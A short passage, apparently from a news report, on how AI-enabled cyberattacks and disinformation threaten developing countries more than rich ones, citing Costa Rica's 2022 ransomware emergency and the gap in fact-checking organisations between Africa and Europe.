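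Cybersecurity is a more immediate example. The team cite Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a restricted group, and warn that criminals could exploit such capabilities much faster than large organisations can prepare defences. Old computer systems and a shortage of people who can detect attacks make many developing countries easier targets. In 2022 ransomware hit several ministries in Costa Rica, and the government declared a national emergency. That attack came before ChatGPT, so it shows how much damage weak defences allow, but not what AI adds.

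False information also crosses borders easily. In 2025 Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million. The report's evidence suggests that developing countries face greater risks than rich ones from both cyberattacks and disinformation.
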